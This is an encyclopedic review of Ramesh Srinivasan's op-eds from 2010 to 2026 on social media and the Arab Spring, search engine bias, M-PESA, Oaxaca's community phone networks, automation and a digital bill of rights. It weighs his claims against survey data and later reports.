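# Ramesh Srinivasan's opinion writing on technology, work and democracy, 2010 to 2026

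## Srinivasan's background and his articles on social media and revolt, 2010 to 2012

Ramesh Srinivasan (born 1976) is an American professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he has taught since 2005 and also holds an appointment in design and media arts. Since about 2010 he has written for newspapers and news sites about the effects of digital technology on politics, work and culture. His UCLA faculty page, *Ramesh Srinivasan*, lists a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering from Stanford (1998), a master's in media arts and sciences from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2002) and a doctorate in design studies from Harvard (2005).

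Much of his research is fieldwork outside the West or with indigenous peoples inside it. Wikipedia's *Ramesh Srinivasan* mentions bloggers in Kyrgyzstan, tribal communities in India whose members do not read or write, and Native American communities. He has written three books: *Whose Global Village?* (2017), *After the Internet* (with Adam Fish) and *Beyond the Valley* (2019). During the 2020 presidential campaign, he spoke publicly on behalf of Senator Bernie Sanders as a national surrogate.

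Most of Srinivasan's journalism consists of op-eds, which are signed opinion articles by contributors from outside an outlet's staff. An editor reads an op-ed, but specialists do not review its evidence as they would for a journal article. Op-eds also reach many more people, because other newspapers reprint them and broadcasters ask their writers for comment. An academic's op-eds can therefore shape how the public understands an event while scholars are still collecting data on it. Srinivasan's articles on Egypt appeared within months of the 2011 revolt, before researchers had published most of their surveys of the protesters.

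### The reply to Gladwell and the first articles

In October 2010 the journalist Malcolm Gladwell published an essay in The New Yorker doubting that social media could do much for political organizing. The Nation's *Malcolm Gladwell Surfaces to Knock Social Media in Egypt* quotes his line "The revolution will not be tweeted." According to Brym, Godbout and colleagues (2014) in *Social media in the 2011 Egyptian uprising*, Gladwell argued that dangerous activism depends on strong ties between committed people. He thought Facebook and Twitter are so easy to join that they attract people with weak ties and little commitment, who may sympathize with a protest but are unlikely to risk taking part.

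The New Yorker printed Srinivasan's letter in reply on 25 October 2010. HuffPost published *The Net Worth of Open Networks* on 15 February 2011, four days after Hosni Mubarak resigned as president of Egypt. Wikipedia cites both pieces for his work with Kyrgyz bloggers, whom it credits with overthrowing their government. Srinivasan made a more modest claim in an article later that year. He wrote that blogs had linked activists and opposition politicians with one another and with sympathizers abroad, and that these ties helped some of the leaders of the revolt that drove President Kurmanbek Bakiyev from office in April 2010. He added that the activists never thought the internet would be enough. The Kyrgyz case suggests that online contact may help a few organizers find each other even if it brings nobody else into the street, a role for social media that Gladwell's argument leaves out.

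Srinivasan spent part of June and July 2011 in Egypt, interviewing activists, journalists, taxi drivers and laborers. Soon after he returned, riots broke out in London and British newspapers blamed Facebook and Twitter. He responded in *London, Egypt and the complex role of social media* (2011), which The Washington Post published on 11 August and a blog reprinted the next day as *Seeking out the true role of social media in revolt*. He pointed out that the rioters had mostly used private BlackBerry messages. One British lawmaker wanted to cut off that service, but Srinivasan objected that this would not address the rioters' grievances. He also wrote that the number of people on the street in Egypt may have grown when the regime cut the networks.

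He argued in that article that social media are "neither necessary nor sufficient to make a revolution possible." He put more weight on corruption, economic decline, years of opposition organizing and the relative neutrality of the Egyptian army. But he also called it shortsighted to dismiss the technology. He wrote that groups with a common grievance could merge their memberships on Facebook without confronting the emergency laws, and that journalists took stories from Twitter. Mobile phone video of Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian who set himself on fire in protest, reached Egypt through television channels outside state control.

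NPR broadcast an interview with him the following day, and KANW's *Twitter Helped To Distort Egyptian Protests* (2011) gives the transcript. He contrasted well-off Twitter users, who wrote about liberty, with a Cairo taxi driver who talked to him about wages and job security. He said he was "convinced the revolution would have happened without social media" and that the interesting question was when. He conceded a good deal with that second remark, because most people would count Facebook among the causes if it brought the revolt forward by a year.

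### "Five myths about social media"

The most detailed of the early articles is *Five myths about social media*, which The Washington Post published in September 2011. In it, Srinivasan countered each of five common beliefs with his own fieldwork or published figures.

Srinivasan questioned the belief that social media give power to the people. He cited figures that seem to support it, with more than 5 billion people using mobile phones, 2 billion on the internet and some 750 million on Facebook. He also accepted that Kenyan farmers and Indian fishermen had used phones to get live prices and avoid corrupt middlemen. But he argued that people also need electricity, schooling and media literacy before they can take advantage of a technology, and that the technology has to suit them. His example was a digital museum that his team built with the Zuni of New Mexico. Standard museum descriptions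 alienated the Zuni, who describe objects through stories and rituals. The example is useful for database design but has little to do with political power.

The second myth was that governments easily monitor and censor social media. In 2006 Srinivasan and Adam Fish had worked in Kyrgyzstan, where the state kept Soviet-style control over newspapers and telephones. The authorities had relaxed their rules for the internet, partly in exchange for foreign aid, and they struggled to track scattered users who hid behind proxy servers. One small, aid-dependent state is weak evidence for a general rule, and a few paragraphs later Srinivasan reported Egyptian activists' warning that governments use social media to watch dissidents, infiltrate movements and spread propaganda.

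That warning came under the third myth, "Facebook and Twitter enabled the Arab Spring." He wrote that less than 5 percent of Egyptians used Facebook and less than 1 percent used Twitter. The people he interviewed said they decided to protest because of hardship, admiration for the Tunisian revolution and "street networks," his term for the methods that mosques, unions and community organizers use to rally working-class people. Some bloggers told him they had gone to Tahrir Square, the center of the protests in Cairo, only after the regime shut down the internet. They also recalled failed attempts to organize protests on Facebook. He acknowledged that social media had an indirect effect, through the networks of key activists and through television journalists who took stories from Twitter.

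Srinivasan cited American figures to dispute the idea that only young people use social media. Sixty percent of Facebook users in the United States were 35 or older, and the average Twitter user was 39. He also wrote that two-thirds of all American adults used social networking sites, according to the Pew Research Center. But Pew found that summer that 65 percent of online adults used them, which was about half of all adults.

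The last myth, that social media create a "global village," matters most for his later writing. Srinivasan argued that users rarely meet opinions unlike their own, partly because people choose friends who resemble them. The researcher Ethan Zuckerman had shown that they choose websites in the same way. Srinivasan also pointed to algorithms, the software rules that rank what a user sees, which tailor search results and Facebook feeds to what the user will probably find interesting. In the NPR interview he had already called Twitter "something of an echo chamber," but there he meant that people repeated their friends' messages until a small error became a large one. The September article adds algorithms as a separate cause, but he gave no measure of how much they contributed beyond users' own choices.

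The Post distributed the column to other papers, and newspapers in central Maine and The Sofia Echo in Bulgaria reprinted it. Dennis G. Jerz copied most of the third myth from the Echo onto his blog. A blogger at Big Think called the piece useful and discussed the fifth myth. A year later, in September 2012, Al Jazeera English published Srinivasan's *Taking power through technology in the Arab Spring*.

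### Surveys of the Egyptian protesters

Srinivasan's figure for Facebook was right for January 2011, when the revolt began. Brym and colleagues estimated that about 4.5 percent of Egyptians were registered users that month. The figure was out of date when he published it, because the share had reached 7.7 percent by April. Active Twitter accounts came to about 0.15 percent of the population, well within his figure for Twitter.

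However, the share of the whole population on Facebook is a poor guide to how a protest starts. Five percent of 85 million people is more than four million Facebook users, while the crowds across Egypt on 25 January, the first day, numbered upwards of 30,000. It matters more who the first protesters were and how they came to be there. Tufekci and Wilson (2012), in *Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest*, explain that police under a dictatorship can isolate and crush a small demonstration, so a large turnout at the start is often necessary to set off bigger protests. If Facebook helped to gather the first crowd, it also affected millions of people who had no account. The accounts of bloggers who told Srinivasan that they came out after the shutdown are not evidence either way, because the first crowd had gathered before it.

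Tufekci and Wilson used a survey of 1,050 people who had demonstrated in Tahrir Square, conducted through interviews in late February 2011. Of these, 48 percent had first heard of the protests face to face, 28 percent on Facebook, 13 percent by telephone and about 1 percent on Twitter. Word of mouth was the most common source, as Srinivasan had said, but Facebook's share was large for a website that so few Egyptians used.

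Two surveys of the wider population make it possible to compare protesters with everyone else. In *Three Myths About the Arab Uprisings*, Lust and Wichmann (2012) reported on a June 2012 survey of 1,200 Egyptian adults by two research institutes. Brym and colleagues used a Gallup poll from March and April 2011 to compare 110 people who had demonstrated with 702 who supported the protests but stayed away.

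| Survey | Measure | Protesters | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufekci and Wilson | Had a Facebook profile | 52% | none |
| Lust and Wichmann | Used Facebook | 26% | 8% of the general population |
| Brym and colleagues | Got protest news from Facebook or Twitter | 19% | 7% of supporters who stayed away |

In both national surveys, the protesters' rate is about three times that of the comparison group. The much higher figure from Tahrir Square is probably partly due to the sampling. Interviewers there found most people through referrals from earlier respondents, and 70 percent of the sample had a degree and 80 percent had the internet at home. Tufekci and Wilson say they cannot know how representative the sample was.

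Their main evidence against Srinivasan's position is that protesters who used Facebook to communicate about the protests were more likely to attend on the first day, 25 January. Their odds of attending were about 1.4 times those of other protesters, after adjusting for age, sex, education and use of other media. This corresponds to a 44 percent chance of attending, compared with the sample average of 36 percent. Twitter had a similar association with attendance, and blogs and the telephone had slightly stronger ones. Keen activists may have used every channel they had, in which case Facebook did not cause them to attend.

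A more awkward problem with the first-day result is that Wilson and Dunn (2011) had already rejected the answers it relies on, which concern when people joined. In a footnote to *Digital Media in the Egyptian Revolution*, which described the same survey a year earlier, they judged that too many respondents wanted to have been there from the start. Their suspicion looks reasonable, because more than a third of the sample said they had attended on the first day, when turnout was a small fraction of what it later became. The association is too high if social media users were especially prone to claim an early part, but it may be too low if everyone exaggerated alike. Wilson was an author of both papers, and the second one does not mention the earlier decision.

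The Gallup data avoid that problem because they do not depend on anyone's memory of a date, and they are more favorable to Srinivasan. After Brym and colleagues adjusted for other differences, demonstrators were no more likely than supporters who stayed home to have followed the protests on Facebook or Twitter, although they did rely more on text messages. The two groups differed far more in their civic ties. In the past month, 29 percent of demonstrators had volunteered for an organization, against 4 percent of the others. That fits Srinivasan's account of mosques, unions and neighborhoods. So does the view of Wael Ghonim, an administrator of the Facebook page that called for the January protest, whom Brym and colleagues quote as saying that the revolution "would have happened anyway." No survey can test that claim, because it concerns what would have happened without Facebook. The narrower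 claim that Facebook helped to bring some people out early remains plausible, and Srinivasan's third myth is stated too broadly to allow for it.

Srinivasan's account of the protesters' motives is less well supported. In the Gallup poll, demonstrators were no more likely than supporters who stayed away to have lacked money for food or shelter, and the two groups had similar household incomes. In Lust and Wichmann's analysis of people's stated reasons for joining, nearly half gave freedom and social justice, a similar share gave an end to corruption, and 7 percent gave unemployment alone. There is no reason to doubt the poorer Egyptians who told Srinivasan about wages and prices, but talk of freedom was evidently common well beyond the people writing about it on Twitter.

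## Search engines, fake news and the Global South, 2016 to 2019

By 2017 Srinivasan was writing less about protesters and more about the companies that decide what people see online. Quartz published his essay "Silicon Valley has designed algorithms to reflect your biases, not disrupt them" shortly before his book *Whose Global Village?* came out on 28 February. He argued in both that technology carries the values of the people who design it.

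### The search for Cameroon

Srinivasan began the essay by observing that engineers at companies based in Europe and North America design Facebook and Google, which by his count reached nearly 2 billion users. He feared that their dominance would add to a loss of culture already under way. By one estimate, half of the world's 7,000 languages will disappear within a century, and he expected the meanings they carry to be lost too.

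His example was a Google search for Cameroon, which he made while planning a trip there. The first results were Wikipedia and the CIA's World Factbook, both in English and probably written by people in much richer countries. He found nothing from Cameroon until the third page of results, and fewer than 10 percent of users reach even the second. He thought Google had tailored the list to his location, nationality and language. He had criticized such tailoring in 2011, and now he also blamed the engineers' outlook. He wrote that interfaces, databases and algorithms "represent the values, visions, and belief systems of their designers."

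He proposed that Google and Facebook explain how they order information, and that communities help design the systems. Community members would decide how to classify their knowledge, which ideas to connect and how others could search for them.

Srinivasan conceded that Cameroon has fewer pages because fewer people there are online, but he asked whether Google should still give a country's own pages more weight. If few such pages exist, their absence from the top results is weaker evidence of bias, and a single search cannot show whether the cause is a shortage of pages or Google's ranking. Personalization could also be a cause. In a radio interview, LAist's *A handful of programmers in Silicon Valley are curating your internet experience*, he distinguished it from ranking by popularity, which favors whatever people already search for or link to most.

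For *Digital hegemonies*, Ballatore, Graham and Sen (2017) ran a much larger version of his test. They searched for 188 capital cities on different national versions of Google and worked out where the content came from. Graham (2017) reported in a summary that the United States supplied more than half of the first page of results for 61 countries. Only eight African countries had mostly local results for their capitals. When the researchers looked up Accra on Google's Ghanaian version, they got pages from six countries, five of them in the Global North.

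Personal tailoring therefore probably explains less of the Cameroon result than Srinivasan thought. Search engines do tailor their results, as *Digital Gatekeeping* (Damião, Reis and colleagues, 2025) found for searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict. But Google's Ghanaian version also relied heavily on foreign sources, so he might have seen a similar list from inside Africa. He had also typed the English name of a country where French is the main official language in most regions. Searching for "Cameroun" might have brought up more French-language pages, although many could have come from France, which Graham found to be a major source of results about some African countries.

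The shortage of local pages is real. By one estimate, Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for about 0.7 percent of the world's domain registrations. In *The digital birth of an African city*, Pucciarelli (2019) studied Douala, the largest city in Cameroon, and found that people there pass on knowledge mainly by word of mouth. Weak infrastructure and a lack of skilled people also held back written information, in print and online.

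Graham thought low output was probably much of the reason for the missing local pages, but also blamed Google's preference for pages with many links from other sites. A page from Cameroon with few links stays near the bottom of the results, where few people will see it and link to it. This bias against places that came online late could persist even if Cameroonians published more. Graham did not say how much each cause contributes. To find out, researchers would have to compare local pages' share of the results with their share of all relevant pages on the web.

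Ranking by links is a choice, and Srinivasan is right that its effects are not neutral. His inference about the designers is harder to support. An engineer from Cameroon who ranked pages by links would have produced much the same list, because the method favors whichever countries already have the most pages and links. Changing the method would make more difference, for instance by giving local pages extra weight, as Srinivasan suggested. Even then, some Cameroonians would gain more than others. Pucciarelli found that international companies accounted for a third of the activity in Douala's online presence, and that the better-served coastal districts were the most visible. Srinivasan also did not explain how a search engine should rank pages when two communities classify the same subject differently.

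### Open algorithms and closed knowledge

Srinivasan's call to "open up the black box" of search and personalization algorithms seems at odds with his rejection, in the same essay, of the view that all information should be free, which he associated with hackers and Californian liberals. Friends among the Zuni, with whom he had built a digital museum, told him that their sacred knowledge could bring curses upon the world if it fell into the wrong hands, so they guard it for everyone's sake as well as their own.

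The two positions are compatible if Srinivasan's concern is who has control. Google can explain how it ranks pages while sacred stories stay unpublished. Both give more say to the people a bad decision would hurt.

Srinivasan did not address two problems. A search engine can rank only what it can find, so if the Zuni keep their knowledge private, outsiders' accounts of them will come first. Google could also argue that keeping its ranking rules secret protects everyone, since marketers who know the rules can exploit them.

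### Wadhwa's column on fake news

A few weeks later, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa applied Srinivasan's ideas to the spread of false news stories in *What Google and Facebook must do about one of their biggest problems*, published in The Washington Post on 12 April 2017. Advertisers were boycotting Google at the time because their ads had appeared beside extremist material. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had said that checking billions of posts would take artificial intelligence and years of research. Wadhwa replied that technology companies had dealt with email spam quickly once they had a financial reason.

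Wadhwa summarized *Whose Global Village?* and credited Srinivasan with three proposals:

- Companies should explain how they select content, without having to publish their code. Facebook could tell a user that a post appeared because of location or shared friends, and Google could let people change the order of their results.
- Users should be able to set filters for the parts of the world and the range of political opinion they want to see.
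- Companies should bring back open-ended browsing, with tools that display the credibility of news and let people read posts from outside their own network.

Srinivasan had made the first proposal on the radio, where he said that companies should give people "a sense of why they see what they see." He later went further and called for public audits of algorithms.

Such an explanation would help users understand their feeds, but not work out whether a story is true. The filters depend on people wanting to read their opponents, which Srinivasan's own 2011 column gave reason to doubt. A credibility display deals with false stories most directly, but someone would have to decide which sources are credible. If Facebook did so, it would gain more of the power that Srinivasan and Wadhwa wanted to limit.

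InsideHook's *Expert Strategy to Force Google and Facebook to End Fake News* (2017) summarized the column on the day it appeared and listed the three proposals. The Indian startup site Inc42 reprinted the column with permission, and the futurist Gerd Leonhard quoted Wadhwa on his own website. Wadhwa also wrote a shorter version, *The internet's biggest challenge is how to handle the hate*, for the magazine Dialogue, and again credited Srinivasan.

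Srinivasan's website lists the Washington Post column among its "Articles" without naming Wadhwa. That list is not a reliable guide to what Srinivasan wrote, because it also includes interviews with him and a news story about the rules of the streaming service Twitch. It is unclear who wrote another piece listed on the site, "Google and Facebook must be held accountable for 'fake news'." It may be Wadhwa's column under a different headline, since Wadhwa used nearly the same words about accountability.

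### "The Global South Is Redefining Tech Innovation"

Srinivasan's 2017 Quartz essay mostly described what Western companies get wrong. His op-ed "The Global South Is Redefining Tech Innovation," which Wired published in 2019, is about what people elsewhere build for themselves. His website dates the op-ed 9 May 2020, but it also dates the Quartz essay May 2020, so these are evidently the dates the items were added to the site. Srinivasan uses "Global South" to mean Africa, South Asia and South America, though one of his three cases is in Mexico.

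The first case is a business in Nairobi that makes 3D printers from scrap. In *Resurrected tech*, a video for Big Think, Srinivasan identified it as AB3D, short for Africa Born 3D. He connected it with *jua kali*, Swahili for "hot sun," the name for the outdoor workshops where Kenyans repair old devices and build new ones from their parts. He said the printers' parts are largely but "not completely" recycled. He also said the printers perform better than American ones at a fraction of the cost, but he gave no prices or test results.

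#### M-PESA

The second case is M-PESA, a Kenyan service that lets people send money by text message without a bank account. Customers give cash to a shopkeeper who sells phone credit, and the shopkeeper adds the amount to their balance. M-PESA is by far the largest of the three cases and fits his argument least well.

The British company Vodafone, the parent group of the Kenyan phone company Safaricom, started M-PESA with the help of British aid. Hughes and Lonie (2007), in *M-PESA*, describe how they developed the service there. In 2003, Nick Hughes won a grant from a fund run by the UK's Department for International Development (DFID). The department contributed £910,000 and Vodafone £990,000, according to DFID's *Talking technology with my mum* (2013). Sagentia, another British company, wrote the software.

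Kenyans also had a large part in developing M-PESA. Safaricom ran the pilot and provided its network of shops, a Kenyan bank held the money, and a Kenyan lender supplied the first customers. The original plan was for borrowers to receive and repay small loans by phone, but by the launch in March 2007 the main service was sending money from one person to another. People in several African countries had already been sending each other phone credit before any such service existed. Vodafone's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) fairly describes M-PESA as a joint development with Safaricom.

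M-PESA still involved banks and foreign control. According to *Mobile Payments go Viral*, Vodafone owned the server that held the accounts, and Safaricom deposited the full value of customers' balances in two regulated banks. Mawson (2026) reported in *Vodacom hits 250m subscribers as earnings climb 26%* that Vodacom, a South African phone company, raised its stake in Safaricom from 35 to 55 percent in 2026. Jani (2026) found a similar dependence in other Kenyan projects in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, with even those meant to strengthen national control relying on foreign infrastructure, money and expertise.

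Srinivasan's figure of "more than 100 million" users was also wrong, since the real number when he wrote was well under half that. Vodacom (2019) counted 36.1 million M-PESA customers across the network, including Safaricom's. Safaricom's *2019 Sustainable Business Report* (2019) gives 22.6 million active customers in Kenya alone. The total was 40 million in Vodacom's *Preliminary results* (2020) and 51 million in Vodafone's *M-Pesa* (2022). Statista's *Number of M-Pesa customers from 2017 to 2024* gives 66.2 million for March 2024. Mawson gives a figure of 108 million for late 2026, but it covers all of Vodacom's financial services customers.

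M-PESA is important despite the error. DFID reported that by 2013, 19 million Kenyans were using it, while only 7 million had a bank account. Its history also supports Srinivasan's more general claim about design. Hughes and Lonie looked for ready-made software but rejected it because its makers had taken "Western banking infrastructure as the point of reference." They had a new system built around basic phones and local shops. British developers could avoid the usual assumptions by working in Kenya with the people who would use the service, so where a designer comes from seems to matter less than Srinivasan suggested in Quartz.

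#### The Oaxaca phone network

The third case, in the Mexican state of Oaxaca, is closer to what Srinivasan had in mind. Large phone companies had refused to serve many indigenous mountain villages, so the villages set up their own networks. *In Oaxaca, an Unlikely Union Between Hackers and Indigenous Peoples*, an extract from his book *Beyond the Valley*, describes Telecomunicaciones Indígenas Comunitarias (TIC), an organization that had brought service to at least 63 communities and more than 3,500 people. Users paid 42 pesos a month, about two dollars, and village assemblies made the main decisions. Srinivasan acknowledges that the networks relied on commercial internet providers and that long-distance calls often passed through servers in the United States.

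In the extract, Srinivasan presents Talea de Castro as the first community to join and predicts that a large company such as Movistar would probably charge exorbitant rates if it ever came. He leaves out what happened to the village's network. Sapiens' *Why a Mexican Village's DIY Cellphone Network Matters*, by an anthropologist who had known Talea since 1994, describes its history. The village put in 400,000 pesos and switched on the network in 2013 with help from Rhizomatica, an organization co-founded by an American. More than 700 people subscribed within weeks. The network collapsed over the next few years, amid hostility from state legislators and accusations of mismanagement. Movistar took over, partly because residents wanted smartphones and faster connections than their own system could provide.

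Other villages had more success. By about 2021 the cooperative linked some 4,000 people in nearly 70 communities, according to Sapiens. That is good evidence that villagers can run a phone service where companies see no profit. Talea's experience suggests that such a service may struggle to keep its users once a company starts competing.

Nathan Schneider (2019) made a similar complaint in his review of *Beyond the Valley* for Times Higher Education. Schneider, a media scholar whom Srinivasan interviewed for the book, welcomed its attention to places outside California. But he pointed out that the first 16 of its 25 chapters are a largely American critique of Silicon Valley, and that fewer than 100 of its more than 300 pages deal with examples abroad. He also wanted more detailed proposals for reducing the power of the large companies. M-PESA reached tens of millions of people with a large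 company's money and shops, while the Oaxaca cooperative stayed independent and reached a few thousand. Readers could reasonably ask how a project might grow as M-PESA did and still belong to its users.

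## Automation, workers and a digital bill of rights, 2019 to 2021

*Beyond the Valley*, Srinivasan's book that describes the Oaxaca phone networks, came out on 29 October 2019. The same day, the Los Angeles Times published his op-ed *Automation is likely to eliminate nearly half our jobs* (2019), which discusses Americans who may lose their work to technology that other people own and proposes ways to share the gains from automation more widely. A member of an online forum reposted the text as *The U.S. Is Unprepared for Workforce Automation (Opinion)* and added a preface predicting that AI would make socialism the only rational economic system, which Srinivasan did not predict.

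He argued that higher productivity once improved workers' lives, but that investors and executives now take most of the benefit and use their wealth to influence politics and markets. He added that automation can harm people who keep their jobs. Amazon tracks how many breaks its warehouse workers take and how many boxes they scan an hour, and its software can issue warnings and even dismissals.

Some of his figures on inequality mix up income and wealth. He compared the median wage of Amazon's warehouse workers, $28,466 a year, with the $8,961,187 an hour that he said Jeff Bezos, then the company's chief executive, was making. Counting every hour of the year, Bezos's figure comes to $78.5 billion. That must be a rise in the value of his shares rather than pay, and shares can also fall. Srinivasan also wrote that the top tenth of 1 percent of Americans earn nearly as much as the bottom 90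 percent combined. That is close to some estimates of wealth, but far from true of earnings.

### The 47 percent forecast

Srinivasan began by citing "a recent study from Oxford University" that he said estimated that as many as 47 percent of jobs in developed nations would vanish within 25 years. The study, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), was six years old and covered only the United States. It estimated the share of jobs that computers might become able to do, "perhaps" within "a decade or two." Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

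Frey and Osborne chose 70 occupations they felt confident about and, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labeled each as fully automatable or not. They then used a US Labor Department database to describe 702 occupations by nine characteristics, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. An algorithm learned which characteristics went with each label and gave every occupation a probability of automation. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of American workers in 2010.

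To check the method, they trained the algorithm on half of the labeled occupations and tested it on the rest. It scored almost 0.9, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Their labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the test could not confirm that they were right, because most of the technology was not yet in wide use. The method also left out wages, regulation and public resistance, which all affect whether an employer buys a machine that could do the work.

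Forty-seven percent of the jobs in the study is about 65 million. For comparison, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending largely on how fast employers adopt automation. They think that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one in seven displaced workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining.

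Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic, a shortfall of between 4 and 5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that companies were failing to hire people rather than laying them off. They suspect AI is a cause, but also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

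Young people seem to be losing the most. According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

None of this is close to half of all jobs. But Srinivasan's 25-year forecast runs until 2044, and AI is improving quickly, so it is too early to say he was wrong about the total. He was right to expect losses in white-collar work. Frey and Osborne had put office clerks at high risk, but they expected computers to replace mainly people with low wages and little education. They thought most jobs in science, engineering and management were safe for some time. Economists still disagree about who will lose most. Ramírez and colleagues place more than 70 percent of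 declining employment in the lower-paid two-fifths of the workforce.

### Payment for data

Srinivasan asked readers to imagine that Facebook paid its users for the data they give it for free. He noted that the company took in $55.8 billion in 2018, but he did not calculate what each user would get. Facebook reported about 2.3 billion monthly users at the end of that year. Split evenly among them, its revenue would have come to about $24 each, or $2 a month, and its profit of roughly $22 billion to less than $10 each.

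Americans might have received several times the average, because advertisers pay more to reach them. Even ten times the average would have been less than 1 percent of the Amazon wage that Srinivasan quoted. Payment for data therefore cannot do much for people who lose their jobs. The case for it is stronger as a matter of fairness, or as a way to make companies collect less data. But it could also lead to more collection, since people short of money would have a reason to reveal more about themselves.

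Martin Tisné, who worked for the philanthropic organization Luminate, had already made a more basic objection in *It's time for a bill of data rights* (2018). He called data ownership a "flawed, counterproductive way of thinking about data." Even without a person's data, a company can make predictions about them from data on other people. A court might use such a prediction to decide bail, and a defendant harmed by it would gain nothing from owning their own records. Tisné wanted legal protection against unreasonable surveillance, hidden manipulation and unfair discrimination based on data, whoever the data came from. In *The Data Delusion* (2020) he argued again that protecting individuals' data is not enough when the harm is collective.

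Srinivasan did not mention ownership in the Los Angeles Times, and a company could pay for data without treating it as property. He came closer to the view Tisné criticized the following year, when he wrote with a co-author that our data "are ours and no one else's."

### Works councils, cooperatives and basic income

The op-ed's other proposals would give workers more control over technology or an income that does not depend on a job. Srinivasan described Swedish miners who now operate machinery by joystick from a safe control room and have kept their wages and benefits. He credited this to "worker councils," which he said sit on the supervisory boards of European companies and have a say in introducing new technology.

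He conflated two institutions. German employees can elect a works council and, in larger companies, some members of the supervisory board. Sweden has no general system of works councils. Unions there negotiate with employers over new technology and appoint employee members to company boards. The miners are good evidence that workers with bargaining power can benefit from automation, but they owe that power mainly to their unions.

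Srinivasan also recommended platform cooperatives, which are online services owned by their workers or users. He asked readers to imagine an Uber in which drivers own a significant share, and cited Fairmondo, a German marketplace owned by its sellers. Such a service could in principle grow large and still belong to its members, which none of the examples in his Wired op-ed had done.

Srinivasan wrote that platform cooperatives already generated more than $2.36 trillion in revenue, but that figure is the 2013 turnover of the world's 300 largest cooperatives and mutual companies of every kind. The International Co-operative Alliance reported it as $2,360.05 billion in *6.9% Growth confirms 4 year upward trend in global co-operative business* (2015). The largest of these businesses was a Japanese insurer, and 40 percent of the 300 were in insurance. Another 32 percent were in food and farming,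 and 17 percent were in wholesale and retail trade.

Platform cooperatives are easy to confuse with older cooperatives because their supporters cite the older ones' success. On its *Benefits* page, the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes the model, includes the $2.2 trillion turnover of the largest cooperatives among its arguments for building new online ones.

Srinivasan had no reliable total for platform cooperatives to use. As late as 2025, Tortorici wrote in *Mapping Platform Cooperatives* that nobody had published a quantitative study of a large number of them. He presented results from his survey in *Un'alternativa al capitalismo digitale?* (2026). Of the 86 organizations that replied, 27 were active platform cooperatives, and only six had revenue of at least $1 million in 2023. The survey missed some, but the movement's own directory listed just 643 projects in January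 2026. Those projects would need to average about $3.7 billion in revenue to reach Srinivasan's total.

Lack of money was the most serious problem the cooperatives reported. More than half of the 27 had received $100,000 or less in investment since they began. Tortorici also studied The Drivers Cooperative, which opened in New York in 2021 and closely resembles the Uber that Srinivasan imagined. It signed up 12,000 drivers and spent millions of dollars on its own app, a decision one person involved called its biggest mistake. Revenue fell by 60 percent in the first half of 2024, amid late payments and disputes over who was in charge. By then the cooperative depended on Access-A-Ride, a public transit program for disabled passengers, instead of ordinary ride-hailing. It has since elected a new board and launched a new app, and Tortorici credits it with legislative gains for drivers. Its history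 suggests that a driver-owned company still needs capital and skilled engineers, which Uber can get more easily.

Srinivasan's last proposal for people without work was a basic income, a monthly payment they would receive whether or not they had a job. He said that Stockton in California, Sweden, Finland and Spain were already testing the idea, but Finland's trial had ended the previous December and had paid only people who were unemployed when it began. He suggested that companies that eliminate jobs should pay part of the cost.

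That would be hard to arrange if companies mostly cut jobs by not hiring, as the Burning Glass researchers found. Nobody can easily count the people a company would have hired without AI. A general tax on profits would avoid this problem, but it would also fall on companies that had replaced nobody.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, objects to making cash payments the main answer. Irwin and Brown report his view that the government should aim for full employment and use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. Srinivasan wanted workers to have more power as well as more money, so by his own standards this is a serious objection to basic income. But people with a secure income can more easily refuse a bad job. Which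 policy would help more depends partly on whether the government can create enough jobs that people want.

### The digital bill of rights

Srinivasan closed the op-ed by calling for a "digital bill of rights" that would include a commitment to technologies that serve the greater good and would rethink citizens' roles in technology and work. He did not list specific rights.

Srinivasan also listed no rights in an essay for the website Thrive Global, written just before *Beyond the Valley* came out, although he said the book argues for a digital bill of rights. He argued in the essay that people needed legal protection, citing the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's use of illegally obtained Facebook data on 70.6 million Americans to target advertising for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Mark Zuckerberg had promised to police Facebook better, but Srinivasan doubted that a company whose business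 depends on personal data would restrain itself. He contrasted Facebook with Ushahidi, a nonprofit service from Kenya for mapping reports of violence or election problems, whose makers had pledged not to gather personal data.

The Guardian put the phrase in a headline on 28 January 2020, when it published his op-ed *Americans need a 'digital bill of rights'. Here's why*. On 11 June CNN published *How Silicon Valley is putting our rights at risk*, which he wrote with Rene Bermudez. They set out five demands:

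- Companies should disclose what data they collect about people, who collects it and for what purposes.
- The public should govern and audit algorithms and AI systems, including facial recognition.
- Companies should pay the people whose data they use to make money.
- The government should actively investigate large technology companies under antitrust law.
- People should receive notice whenever they interact with an AI system.

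In October, the bill of rights had been partly about work, and payment for data had been a separate idea. By June the bill included payment for data, but works councils, cooperatives and basic income had disappeared. Current events probably explain much of the change. An election was five months away, conspiracy theories about Covid-19 were spreading online, and people across the country were protesting against the police. In the CNN article, Srinivasan and Bermudez criticized Amazon for selling facial recognition software to police departments, and asked how policing would change if Black Lives Matter had a say in how engineers designed such systems. Srinivasan had made a similar argument about communities and search engines in Quartz in 2017, but a badly designed facial recognition system could lead to someone's arrest.

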